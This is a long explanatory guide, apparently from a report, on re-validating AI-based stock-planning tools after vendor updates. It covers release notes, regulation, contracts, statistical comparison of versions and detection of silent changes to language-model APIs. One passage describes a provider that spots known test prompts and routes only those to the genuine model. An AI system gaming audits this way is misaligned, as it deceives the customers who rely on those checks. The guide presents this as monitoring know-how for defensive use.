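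Counting zeros separately matters because an update that turns missing values into zeros lowers the share of missing values, which looks like an improvement. Outlier correction happens after the data have arrived, so checking it also requires comparing the raw sales history with the cleaned one. If an update doubles the number of corrected weeks, the planner should look at the largest corrections first.

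Too many alarms can make checks useless. If the distributor ran all five checks on ten feeds every day, and each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would get a false alarm about every two days. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) worked on this problem at a large technology company in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*. Their method was on average 2.1 times as precise as an earlier one, where precision is the share of alarms that point to real faults. If 20 of every 100 alarms were real with the earlier method, about 42 would be real with the new one.

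Comparing totals with the source is less likely to cause false alarms than comparing this week with recent weeks, because both totals describe the same stock at the same moment. The distributor can therefore set a tight limit, perhaps 20 cases to allow for counting errors. A gap of 300 cases would then stop the 13-pallet order. Once the supplier had confirmed the shipment, the distributor could enter 1,400 cases by hand and order ten pallets.

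## Deciding whether an approval still holds after an update

In every example so far, the same person at the hypothetical distributor checked the same settings and followed the same approved written process each week, yet the tool recommended 10, 8 or 13 pallets, depending on what the vendor had changed. To decide whether its approval still holds, the distributor has to look at the software and data behind the process.

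### What makes a process stable

Statistical process control is a set of methods for judging whether a process still behaves as it used to. Walter Shewhart developed it in the 1920s for factories that made telephone equipment. He defined a process as under control, or stable, if past experience lets people predict, within limits, how its results will vary.

The results of a stable process still vary because of many small influences that are always present, such as customers buying a little more one week and a little less the next. Statisticians call these influences common causes. A special cause comes from outside the usual influences, as when a factory switches to a different steel, and it makes past results a less reliable guide. A stable process can still give poor results. For example, a forecast that is always about 200 cases too low is stable, and the distributor can plan around the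 error.

The written procedure is only one part of a process. If a factory replaces a cutting machine, its process has changed even if the operator's instructions are the same. A new forecasting model changes the distributor's process in the same way.

Factories look for special causes with a control chart, which plots results over time and usually has limits three standard deviations above and below the average. The distributor could chart its weekly forecast misses. These average zero with a standard deviation of 150 cases, so the limits would be 450 cases either way. If nothing is wrong, a miss will fall outside the limits about once in 370 weeks. If the new model forecasts 960 cases while customers still buy 1,000, the misses will average 40 cases and one will fall outside the limits about once in 270 weeks. The distributor could therefore wait five years for a warning, and during that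 time its risk of running out would be about one fortnight in six, higher than before the update. When it knows the date of an update, it should end the old record there instead of waiting for the chart to show a change.

Routine retraining can be an exception. If a vendor retrains the model every month by the same method, retraining is one of the common causes. A trial that ran through several retrainings provides evidence about it, unlike a trial with one fixed model.

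### What the approval evidence covers

Suppose the distributor approved its tool after a trial of 30 separate fortnights without running out of stock. In the earlier notation, the trial is evidence about F(D, S, V₀), the old software running on the data from those fortnights. After an update, the tool calculates F(D, S, V₁), and the trial contains no results from the new version.

The evidence is modest even for the old software. If the risk of running out in any fortnight were 10%, the distributor would have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 independent fortnights without a shortage, so the trial can't show that the risk is much lower than 10%. A few good weeks after the update are even weaker evidence. If the risk were one in six, the distributor would have about a 40% chance of getting through five independent fortnights without a shortage.

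Some of the earlier evidence may still apply. If the vendor replaced only the forecasting model, earlier checks of the stock connector and the ordering rule remain valid, because those parts still process the same input in the same way. The distributor needs new evidence about the forecast and about any setting it adjusted to offset the old model's errors.

Approval evidence is also specific to the data on which the customer gathered it. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a medicine maker whose AI tool rated the risk of production incidents. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A periodic review then found that incidents from one site were always rated medium or low. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging.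 When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, the model gave low ratings, even to some incidents that should have been rated high.

In Bhandari's account, the company had extended the tool to a site that its training data did not cover, and no update was involved. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone does so again. The distributor would be in a similar position if it approved its tool for tinned goods and then began using it for fresh food.

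### Recording the versions in use

To know what an approval covers, the distributor needs a dated record of the software it tested. The version numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | At approval | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Planning tool release | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Forecasting model | Version 4, trained on sales to January | Version 5, trained on sales to August |
| Ordering rule | 2.1 | 2.1 |
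| Connectors and cleaning rules | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Language model and its instructions | Pinned version, instructions of 1 March | Same |
| Settings | 95%, one week, 100 cases | Same |
| Stored order: forecast, claimed error, result | 1,000, 150, ten pallets | 960, 100, eight pallets |

The distributor should fill in the middle column before the update, because the vendor may be unable to reconstruct it later. The last row contains the results of running one stored order through the tool. These results can reveal a change even if the version numbers are incomplete.

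Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the need for a version number. Abraham and Bucknall point out that such controls can reduce variation within one version of a language model but don't guarantee that the provider will keep that version in service.

### Reading the release notes

Release notes list what the vendor changed, usually by feature, so a planner has to work out which features can affect the recommendation.

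Oracle's (2023) release guide for a set of retail planning products is a useful starting point for customers. A table rates each of 15 features as small or large, and shows whether it is active on delivery and whether the customer has to act. The two large features are new services that stay off until the customer acts. The other 13 are small, active on delivery and, according to the table, need no action.

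One of the small items, "Automatically Determine Forecast Source", removes a setting. Customers used to choose one source of approved forecasts for their whole system, either Oracle's Retail Demand Forecasting or its AI Foundation service. The software now chooses the source for each type of forecast run, using Retail Demand Forecasting if the customer has linked the run type to it and AI Foundation if not. A customer who had chosen AI Foundation for everything could therefore start receiving some forecasts from Retail Demand Forecasting. If the two sources forecast 1,000 and 960 cases for the distributor, with the same claimed error of 150, its order would fall from ten pallets to nine.

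Oracle doesn't report that this happened to anyone. Its rating fits its own definition of "small", which covers minor changes to fields, checks or programs that Oracle expects to have minimal impact on users. But a minor change to a program can still greatly affect an order, so a planner should first review the features that are active on delivery, whatever their rating.

The feature descriptions matter as well as the table. For "Load Aggregate Facts to Planning", the table lists no customer action, but the description tells customers to configure each connection themselves. A planner who read only about new features would also miss the list of fixed faults. In one of these, the software did not properly carry over supplier data when a product changed supplier. Oracle warns that this list is incomplete in some cases.

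Microsoft's *What's new or changed in Demand planning* reports that a setting moved. Before version 1.0.0.1700, customers chose the input for a forecast, such as a particular sales history, in a profile. They now choose it in each forecasting model, along with the version of that history and any filters. The change is probably easier to use and more flexible, as Microsoft says, but an approved process that tells the planner to check the input in the profile now refers to the wrong place.

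The distributor should check that every model still uses the intended input after such a move. If one model uses the raw sales history and another the cleaned one, they may treat the same peak differently. In the earlier example of the hotel's yearly purchase, one treatment gave 18 pallets and the other nine.

Microsoft's shorter release notes can also include changes that affect forecasts. Microsoft lists no new features for version 1.0.0.1132, but that version fixed a fault that put zeros into processed data and "improved" the best-fit forecast model in a way the notes don't explain. Since version 1.0.0.1182, a best-fit calculation succeeds as long as at least one of its candidate models produces a result. Customers avoid a failed run but may not notice that the tool had fewer models to choose from. A later version lists the algorithm and average percentage error for each product and location,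 so the distributor can save that list before an update and compare it with the new one.

### Accepting, testing or postponing

Once the distributor has read the notes, it can sort the update by what it could affect.

| What the update can affect | Example | What the earlier approval still covers | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | Oracle's renamed menus | Data, calculation and advice | Accept |
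| Data reaching the tool | New connector or cleaning rule | The calculation, if the data are correct | Test the data against the source |
| Calculation | New forecasting model, ordering rule or optimiser | Data connections | Test the recommendations |
| Advice | New language model or instructions | The calculated quantity | Test if planners rely on the advice |
| Unclear | "Improved" best-fit model | Unknown until the vendor explains | Ask the vendor, and test |

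Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar approach for deciding when providers of AI models should disclose or re-evaluate a change. Their triggers include a change to a component and a drift in behaviour. A planning customer needs both triggers, because a list of changed components can't include a silent update.

Anyone who accepts an update without testing it should record the decision and the reason. For example, the vendor may have only renamed three menus. Unchanged settings are not a good enough reason, because an update can change the recommendation without changing the settings. When an update needs a test, the test should cover the parts that the change can affect, including later stages that use their output. For instance, a new forecasting model can expose a weakness in an unchanged optimiser.

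Postponing the update makes sense if a test can't finish before the next order is due, or if the update arrives just before the busiest week of the year. Some customers can't postpone because the vendor installs the upgrades, as Oracle's staff do for its retail cloud products. If an untested version goes live, the distributor can treat its recommendations as unapproved and calculate the order by hand from the last approved forecast and error until the test is complete.

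### Laws that tie an approval to later changes

Regulators have faced the same problem with medical devices, medicines and other high-risk uses of AI. Their rules do not cover most ordinary planning tools, such as one that recommends how many pallets a distributor should buy. The rules are still useful models for a company's own policy.

The maker of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the maker describe the changes, their possible effects, and how it will develop, validate and introduce them. An earlier edition of the guidance divides this method into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can carry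 out the planned changes without a new application for each one.

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some modifications still require a new submission, even with a plan. In draft guidance for devices in general, the FDA also wanted plans to include only a few specific changes that the maker could verify and validate, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*.

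The distributor could adopt the same idea in a one-page policy. It might approve monthly retraining in advance if the method stays the same, the vendor supplies forecasts from both models, and each retrained model passes an agreed test. A new algorithm would need a fresh approval.

Language models make it harder to list the changes in advance. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper invites comments and does not set policy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that such devices may change through the underlying model, prompts, safeguards or the software that coordinates them. Monitoring may therefore have to include the underlying model as well as the device maker's own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled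 Medical Devices* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it occurs after the system goes on the market or into use, falls outside what the vendor planned in the original assessment, and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the vendor defined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications, which resembles the American approach.

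This definition leaves room for argument about when a retrained model affects compliance. Abraham and Bucknall criticise AI governance frameworks more generally for using words such as "material" or "substantial" without specifying when a change requires disclosure or re-evaluation.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The rules may cover a few planning tools, because the Act's list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as well as systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A company that uses AI to assign shifts in this way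 should get legal advice, even if its stock-ordering tool is exempt.

For medicines manufacturing in the EU, the most detailed proposal is a draft called *Annex 22*. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it in 2025. The draft would require manufacturers to document any change to a tested AI model, the system around it or the process in which they use it. They would also have to evaluate whether the model needs a new test and fully justify any decision not to run one. A new data connection or a new site would therefore need an evaluation even if the model itself stayed the same.

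The draft covers only AI models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It is also limited to critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, other models, including language models, should not be used in critical applications. A manufacturer that relies on human review to justify less testing of a model must monitor the reviewers' training and consistency and keep records. A planning customer that accepts an update because "someone checks every order" could reasonably hold itself to the same standard.

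Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and in February the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected to finish the annex by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. Until then, manufacturers have the general rules on computerised systems in Annex 11, which was last substantially updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

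The final text may be less strict about language models. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the agency held a workshop in June and July on possible safeguards. It asked experts how safeguards can remain effective when the underlying model changes, and how manufacturers can stay aware of changes made by cloud suppliers.

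### Updating promptly or keeping the old version

Security is the strongest reason to update promptly. Once a vendor releases a fix, attackers can study it to learn how to break into systems that don't have it. A customer who postpones the fix to keep a forecast from changing may expose its sales records or lose the tool. But if the vendor releases security fixes separately from new forecasting models, the distributor can install the fix at once and test the new model before using it.

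Delaying an update also leaves known faults in place. For example, a customer who stayed on the version before Microsoft's fix for unwanted zeros could have kept using those zeros in its planning. Before updating to get a fix, the customer should check whether the fault affects its own data and whether planners have been correcting for it by hand.

The new version may also be more accurate and let the distributor hold less stock. Zanotti's experiments suggest that the distributor would lose little of this benefit by waiting a short time if the update only retrains a global model. It could lose more by postponing a much better algorithm, so the vendor's evidence for the new algorithm still matters.

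The main argument for pinning a version is that it gives the customer time to compare the old and new versions while both are available. It also lets the customer avoid learning how a new model behaves during the customer's busiest season. However, the customer's buyers, suppliers and data feeds keep changing, so a pinned model can become less suitable without any update.

Pinning a version for too long makes the eventual update harder to assess. If the distributor skips four releases and then has to install them together, any of the four could have changed the recommended order. The vendor may also be about to retire the old version, as language model providers do with pinned models after a year or two, which leaves the distributor less time to test a larger change.

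For most planning tools, a sensible compromise is to install security fixes promptly but keep the old forecasting model or optimiser for a few weeks, with a fixed date for deciding whether to adopt the new one. A longer delay needs a specific reason, such as a failed test or a fault that the vendor has promised to repair.

### Contract terms that help

Much of this depends on what the vendor allows, so the best time to ask is before signing or renewing a contract.

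| Term | What to ask for | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Several weeks' warning of any change that can affect recommendations, including changes by the vendor's suppliers | Time to test before the change goes live |
| Version identifiers | A named version of each component, stored with every recommendation | Linking an order to the software that produced it |
| Test environment | The new version running on the customer's own data | Comparing results without placing orders |
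| Rollback | A fixed period in which the vendor will restore the old version | Returning to approved software if a test fails |
| Permission to test | The right to rerun orders, compare versions and keep the results | Gathering evidence without breaching the contract |

A requirement to give notice of "material changes" is weak if the vendor alone decides what is material, so the contract should name the forecasting model, ordering rule, optimiser, language model, connectors and cleaning rules as components whose changes require notice. The vendor can promise to forward notice of a language model's retirement within a few days of receiving it from the provider, but it can't promise more notice than the provider gives.

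A rollback clause should cover data as well as software. If the new version has rewritten the sales history with a new cleaning rule, restoring the old forecasting model won't restore the old forecast. The vendor would need to keep a copy of the history from before the update.

Permission to test may also depend on other companies, because most of the model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict or could discourage benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest. That protection might not cover a distributor that privately checks its own orders, so the distributor should ask the planning vendor to confirm in writing that such checks are allowed.

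A small distributor may have little power to change a large vendor's standard contract. It can still export its settings, save the forecast and its claimed error every week, and keep a few complete orders with their inputs. If the vendor offers only one concession, a test environment is probably the most valuable, because it lets the distributor see the effects of an update even when the release notes describe them badly or omit them.

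## Testing whether an update has changed the recommendations

Suppose the distributor has a test environment for the new version and now uses the planning tool for 250 products, each of which gets one recommendation a week.

### A procedure for comparing two versions

The test needs a fixed case set, which is a collection of stored planning cases whose inputs do not change. For the distributor, each case covers one product in one week and includes the source records, the data that reached the tool, the settings, the date and the recommendation.

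1. Choose cases by how often they occur and by how much a mistake would cost.
2. Freeze the inputs and settings, including the date that the tool treats as today.
3. Run the old version more than once to measure how much its recommendations vary without an update.
4. Run the new version on the same cases.
5. Compare the results case by case as well as on average.
6. Inspect every large difference and every newly wrong case.
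7. Accept, postpone or reject the update according to limits set before the test.

A random sample of recommendations would probably miss rare but expensive ones. The hotel that buys 900 extra cases once a year affects only one of the distributor's 13,000 recommendations a year, so a random sample of 200 has a 1.5% chance of including it. The distributor therefore draws 200 recommendations at random and adds 40 chosen by hand, such as those for the hotel's week, promotions, new products and weeks without stock. It reports the two groups separately because only the random sample can be used to estimate how often recommendations change in ordinary use.

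Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give similar advice for systems built on language models. They recommend grouping safety tests by consequence as well as frequency, because a tiny average loss can come mostly from rare, severe cases. They also recommend testing each update on a permanent set of test cases and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. Their paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments, but the reasoning applies to the distributor, whose cases from last year include none of this year's new products.

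Step 3 matters most for optimisers with a time limit and for language models. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, notes that a language model's answers can differ slightly between identical requests even at a temperature of zero. If two runs of the old version disagree on 6 of 200 cases and the old and new versions disagree on 7, the update may have changed nothing, but if the old and new versions disagree on 30, the update has almost certainly changed something. The distributor's ordering rule is a fixed formula, so any difference in its result needs an explanation.

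### Judging an order when nobody knows the best one

The distributor can't look up the best possible order for a past week, but it can check for particular kinds of error.

Constraint checks are the simplest tests. A plan that breaks a real constraint is wrong, however little it costs. An order must consist of whole pallets, fit on the lorry and in the warehouse, and meet the supplier's minimum.

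The distributor should recalculate the cost of both plans with the same prices, because the update may have changed how the tool adds up costs. For example, the old version might report a cost of $100,300 for its delivery plan, and the new version $99,900 for its plan. If the new version leaves out a $600 fuel surcharge, its plan actually costs $100,500, which is more than the old plan.

Replay compares each recommendation with what happened afterwards. The distributor gives both versions only the data available on a past date, then calculates how each recommended order would have turned out. Suppose customers wanted 2,250 cases over the two weeks. The ten-pallet order would have left 150 cases unsold, and the eight-pallet order would have been 50 cases short. If storing a leftover case costs 20 cents and a missed sale loses 5 dollars, the ten-pallet order would have cost the distributor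 30 dollars and the eight-pallet order 250 dollars. If customers had wanted only 1,900 cases, the eight-pallet order would have been better, costing 60 dollars instead of 100.

A replay can mislead. If the vendor trained the new model on sales through August, a replay of July tests it on weeks it learned from, so the distributor should use September or later. Sales records also understate demand in weeks when stock ran out, which makes small orders look better than they were. Each order also affects the next, so replaying single weeks can miss an error that builds up. The distributor can reduce this problem by replaying several weeks in sequence and carrying leftover stock forward.

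Some plans have no recorded outcome to test against. If an air traffic tool recommends a different route from the one a flight took, nobody knows what delay the flight would have had on the recommended route. Planners then have to rely more on constraint checks, recalculated costs and expert review.

Another check, metamorphic testing, doesn't require knowing the correct answer. As Commey describes it, a tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, rewording a question should leave the answer the same. The distributor could add 100 cases to the recorded stock and expect the order to fall by exactly one pallet, or raise the service level and expect the order not to shrink. This check can expose a broken rule, but an order that passes may still be too small.

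### Two hundred cases and four more correct orders

Suppose the distributor replays its 200 random cases. It calls an order correct if the order meets every constraint, lasts the two weeks and leaves no more than one week's normal sales in stock. The old version gets 180 right and the new version 184.

| | New version correct | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 172 | 8 | 180 |
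| Old version wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

Accuracy rose from 90% to 92%, but behind the gain of four are 12 newly right cases and 8 negative flips.

To find out whether 12 against 8 is more than luck, the distributor can use an exact paired test, known to statisticians as the exact McNemar test. It ignores the 180 cases on which the versions were both right or both wrong, because they don't favour either one. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 20 cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8, in either direction, is

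p = 2 × [C(20,12) + C(20,13) + ... + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.50

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. Two equally good versions would produce such a split about half the time. The split would have to reach 15 to 5 before p fell below the customary 0.05.

This doesn't prove that the versions are equally good. If the new version really made 6% of cases newly right and 4% newly wrong, the distributor would need about 2,000 cases for an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. The test also assumes that the cases are independent. If most of the 20 come from the same holiday week, they provide less evidence than 20 independent cases would.

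Whatever the value of p, the distributor should inspect the 8 newly wrong orders. They may be trivial errors, such as orders that ended two cases short, or they may share a cause, such as a promotion that the new model ignores. An update that gets more orders right can still lose money if its errors are large. If each newly right order saves 40 dollars and each newly wrong one costs 500, the update loses 3,520 dollars on these 20 orders.

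Some important changes don't affect whether an order counts as correct. If an order falls from 15 pallets to 11 and both count as correct, the table shows no difference. Abbas and colleagues warn of a similar gap in their measure of drift, the share of requests for which two versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or referring the case to a person. A change in what an answer says doesn't count if the outcome stays the same. They also stress that drift only marks cases to inspect and is not itself a failure. The distributor should therefore sort all its cases by the change in pallets and in cost, and inspect those with the largest changes first.

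### How many cases a test needs

If an update harms a share h of all cases, n random cases include at least one harmed case with probability

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With 1% harmed and 200 cases, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

| Share of cases harmed | Chance with 50 cases | Chance with 200 cases | Chance with 300 cases | Cases needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | 95% | About 300 |
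| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 26% | About 3,000 |

Commey recommends test sets of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change and large enough to detect declines "with statistical confidence". This claim is reasonable for large declines but optimistic for small ones. An update that harms 1% of cases would cause two or three bad orders a week for this distributor, and a set of 50 would miss it more often than not.

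The formula also assumes that the checks detect every harmed case in the sample. Even if they do, an update that harms just under 1% of cases has about a 1 in 20 chance of producing no harmed cases in a random sample of 300. For rare situations with serious consequences, selecting cases by hand is far more efficient than enlarging the random sample.

### Limits set before the test

It helps to write the limits down before testing, because a planner who has already seen 8 newly wrong cases may be tempted to decide that 10 would have been acceptable.

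*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a method for companies that build software on language models. The company first writes "production contracts", which are measurable rules for what the model must do. It then groups its test cases by type of risk and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" compares the scores with the rules and holds the update for review if any group fails. In the paper's example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must follow the required format, and no code may break a security rule.

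The distributor's limits could look like this:

| Group | Limit | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | No broken constraints | Passed |
| 40 selected cases | No newly wrong case | Passed |
| 200 random cases | At most 6 newly wrong | Failed, with 8 |
| Recalculated cost of the random cases | At most 1% above the old version | Passed |

The update fails the test even though overall accuracy rose. The distributor can postpone it, ask the vendor to explain the 8 cases, and approve it later if the explanation is good enough.

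A limit like this will sometimes give the wrong result. If the true share of newly wrong cases is 2%, which the distributor would accept, the count will exceed 6 by chance about one time in nine. If the true share is 4%, the update will still pass about three times in ten. A stricter limit would let through fewer bad updates but block more good ones. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their own thresholds by intuition, and they leave open how to set them properly.

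They also tried the method by hand on a small scale, giving 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the public website and running each prompt three to five times. The prompts covered login functions, data validation and structured output. Login and database functions mostly stayed stable across models, while tasks that required JSON, a strict data format, varied more. Several models returned empty data, and one wrote its code in the wrong programming language.

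One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure was the cause, but chance is also a plausible explanation. A model that passes a test four times in five will pass three runs in a row about half the time, so a failure the next day is weak evidence of a change. The website also didn't show exact version identifiers. The trial shows that a small team can use the method, but not how often the gate would give the right result.

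An experiment by Commey gives better support for scoring groups separately. He kept the language models fixed and changed only their instructions, with 30 cases for each type of task. Stricter instructions about the output format improved data extraction for both models. But when he appended general rules to the prompts of one model, Qwen 2.5, the number of answers that met the content and citation requirements fell from 26 of 30 to 9. A planning vendor that adds a few sensible-sounding rules to its assistant could therefore improve one kind of advice and damage another, and the damage might not show in a single average score.

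### Fixed cases, parallel runs and staged rollouts

A fixed case set contains only situations that the distributor thought to store. Two other methods use live data.

In a parallel run, both versions receive the same live inputs, but planners use only one to make decisions. With weekly recommendations for 250 products, four weeks produce 1,000 pairs to compare, including some for products and events that no stored case covers. The planner who places the orders shouldn't see the new version's advice, because it could influence the decision and spoil the comparison.

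A parallel run can also make a data fault easier to spot. In live use, the faulty connector in the earlier example led to an unusual order for only one week. In a parallel run, the old version would keep the real stock at its usual level, so the new version would recommend 13 pallets every week if 300 cases were always on the way. But the new version always starts from stock that the old one has managed, so the run can't show how the new version's orders would affect later weeks.

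A staged rollout does show this, because the new version places real orders for a small part of the business. Suppose the distributor uses it for 25 products, each with the same risks as the product in the earlier example. With the old orders, about 3% of products run out in a fortnight, or fewer than one of the 25. If the new version cuts every order by a fifth, as it did when it cut ten pallets to eight, about 17% will run out, or about four of the 25. The distributor would learn of the problem quickly and at a tenth of the cost of a full release. It should choose the 25 at random and compare them with similar products still on the old version, since a group of products that are easy to plan would make the update look safer than it is.

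| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed case set | Repeatable within hours, and can include rare cases | Misses situations that nobody stored | Nobody, because it places no orders |
| Parallel run | Both versions face the same current data | Doesn't show the effects of the new version's own orders | Nobody, unless the old version is at fault |
| Staged rollout | Measures real results over several weeks | Groups may differ, and rare events may not occur | Customers of the products in the trial |

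Using these tests in this order makes sense because each is slower or riskier than the one before. The distributor can reject an obviously faulty version within a day and needs to try a rollout only with a version that has passed the other tests.

### Changes that nobody announces

To find a silent update, the distributor can rerun part of its fixed case set on a schedule. Every Monday, for example, it could send 20 cases through the live software, without placing orders, and compare the forecasts, claimed errors and recommendations with the stored ones. If a forecast differs even though the inputs and settings are identical, the vendor has probably changed or retrained something.

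For a language model, the answers may be the only evidence of a change. Abraham and Bucknall note that none of the nine providers they examined reveals in its responses how it routed a request. Reruns usually detect lasting changes but often miss occasional faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as one at Anthropic did in early August 2025, a rerun of 20 cases has only a 15% chance of encountering it.

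Researchers have developed more sensitive tests for language models. These black-box tests use only what the service returns. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares two collections of answers to the same prompts, either from two services or from one service at two times. The test counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same collection match more often than answers from different collections, the models probably differ. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the software shuffles the answers between the collections many times and counts how often this produces a difference at least as large.

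With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each and a false alarm rate set at 5%, this test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught about three in four of the changes. The changes were watermarks and quantisation (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money). Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one company) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The result shows that some companies served altered models, but it does not show that the models changed while customers were using them.

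Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got much weaker results with the same kind of test. For smaller models with reduced precision, it caught fewer than 20% of substitutions and usually close to 5%, which is no better than the false alarm rate. For larger models, it also did no better than the false alarm rate when only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore treats mixed routing, where only some requests go to a different model, as a separate problem and tries to estimate the share of those requests.

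Cai and colleagues also found that the same model can give different outputs on different services. They sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the models, with each model set to always choose the most probable token, and the outputs never matched exactly. A customer should therefore compare a service's answers with its own past answers, not with those from another company's copy. A dishonest provider could also recognise known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so it helps to replace some of the test prompts from time to time.

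Other methods cost much less to run. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain more information than the chosen token. If the probability of "accept" fell from 0.55 to 0.53, a customer would need thousands of answers to detect the change from the answers alone, but could read it almost directly from the probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests one token and compares the average log probabilities over time. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned these values.

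Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most probable. At a temperature of zero, the model returns sometimes one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in its weights can make it return the same one every time. To find such prompts, they send short inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. The method would be hard to use in this form with Anthropic's current API, which no longer accepts a temperature setting.

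Both papers tested methods on models with small, known changes. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Test by Gao and colleagues, at a temperature of zero | 0.88 | $67 |
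| Test by Gao and colleagues, original temperature | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |

The second and third rows come from the 2026 paper and the others from the 2025 paper. The two papers used different sets of altered models, so small differences in score mean little. The researchers were also comparing their own methods with rival ones. Even so, the differences in cost are so large that price is no longer a good reason for a planning vendor not to monitor its language model.

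False alarms are a bigger obstacle. An hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year. For live monitoring, the 2025 paper therefore counted a change only when its test score rose at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. It flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no record of actual changes to check these against. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

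The 2026 paper found 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. It used different endpoints and a different threshold, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more common. Together AI's public changelog directly confirmed one of the eight, in which the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one.

These methods can show that a language model has probably changed, but not whether its advice has become worse. They also need direct access to the model, which usually only the planning vendor has. The distributor could ask the vendor to run one of these methods and report any likely change. The distributor could then rerun its own cases to see whether the advice still leads to the right orders.

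### A control chart of overrides

Planners leave another trace of a changed tool when they override its recommendations, and this record costs almost nothing to keep. Suppose the distributor's planners normally override 8% of the 250 weekly recommendations, or 20. A control chart for this share has an upper limit of

0.08 + 3 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 250) ≈ 0.131

The limit is about 13%, so 33 overrides in a week trigger an alarm. If the process had not changed, an alarm would occur about once in six years.

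The weekly chart is slow to detect moderate changes. If an update raises the true override rate to 12%, there are on average 30 overrides a week, and the count reaches the alarm limit of 33 in only about three weeks in ten. There's about a one in six chance that five weeks pass without an alarm. If the distributor instead pools four weeks, it has 1,000 recommendations, and the alarm limit drops to about 10.6%. The chance of an alarm is then about 92%, compared with 77% for four separate weekly checks. The distributor has to wait four weeks for that result, so it makes sense to keep both charts.

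The weekly chart of overrides is little use for detecting an update that harms only 1% of recommendations. Even if planners spot and override every harmed recommendation, the average number of overrides rises only from 20 to 22 or 23 a week, which triggers an alarm in less than one week in 50. A separate chart for promotions or expensive products may reveal a problem that doesn't show in the overall rate, although rates for small groups also vary more from week to week.

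The distributor should also investigate an unusually low override rate, here seven overrides or fewer. The new version may be better, or planners may have stopped checking its recommendations carefully. Planners also override for many reasons besides a bad recommendation. And if they accept every eight-pallet order because it looks normal, the override rate won't rise.

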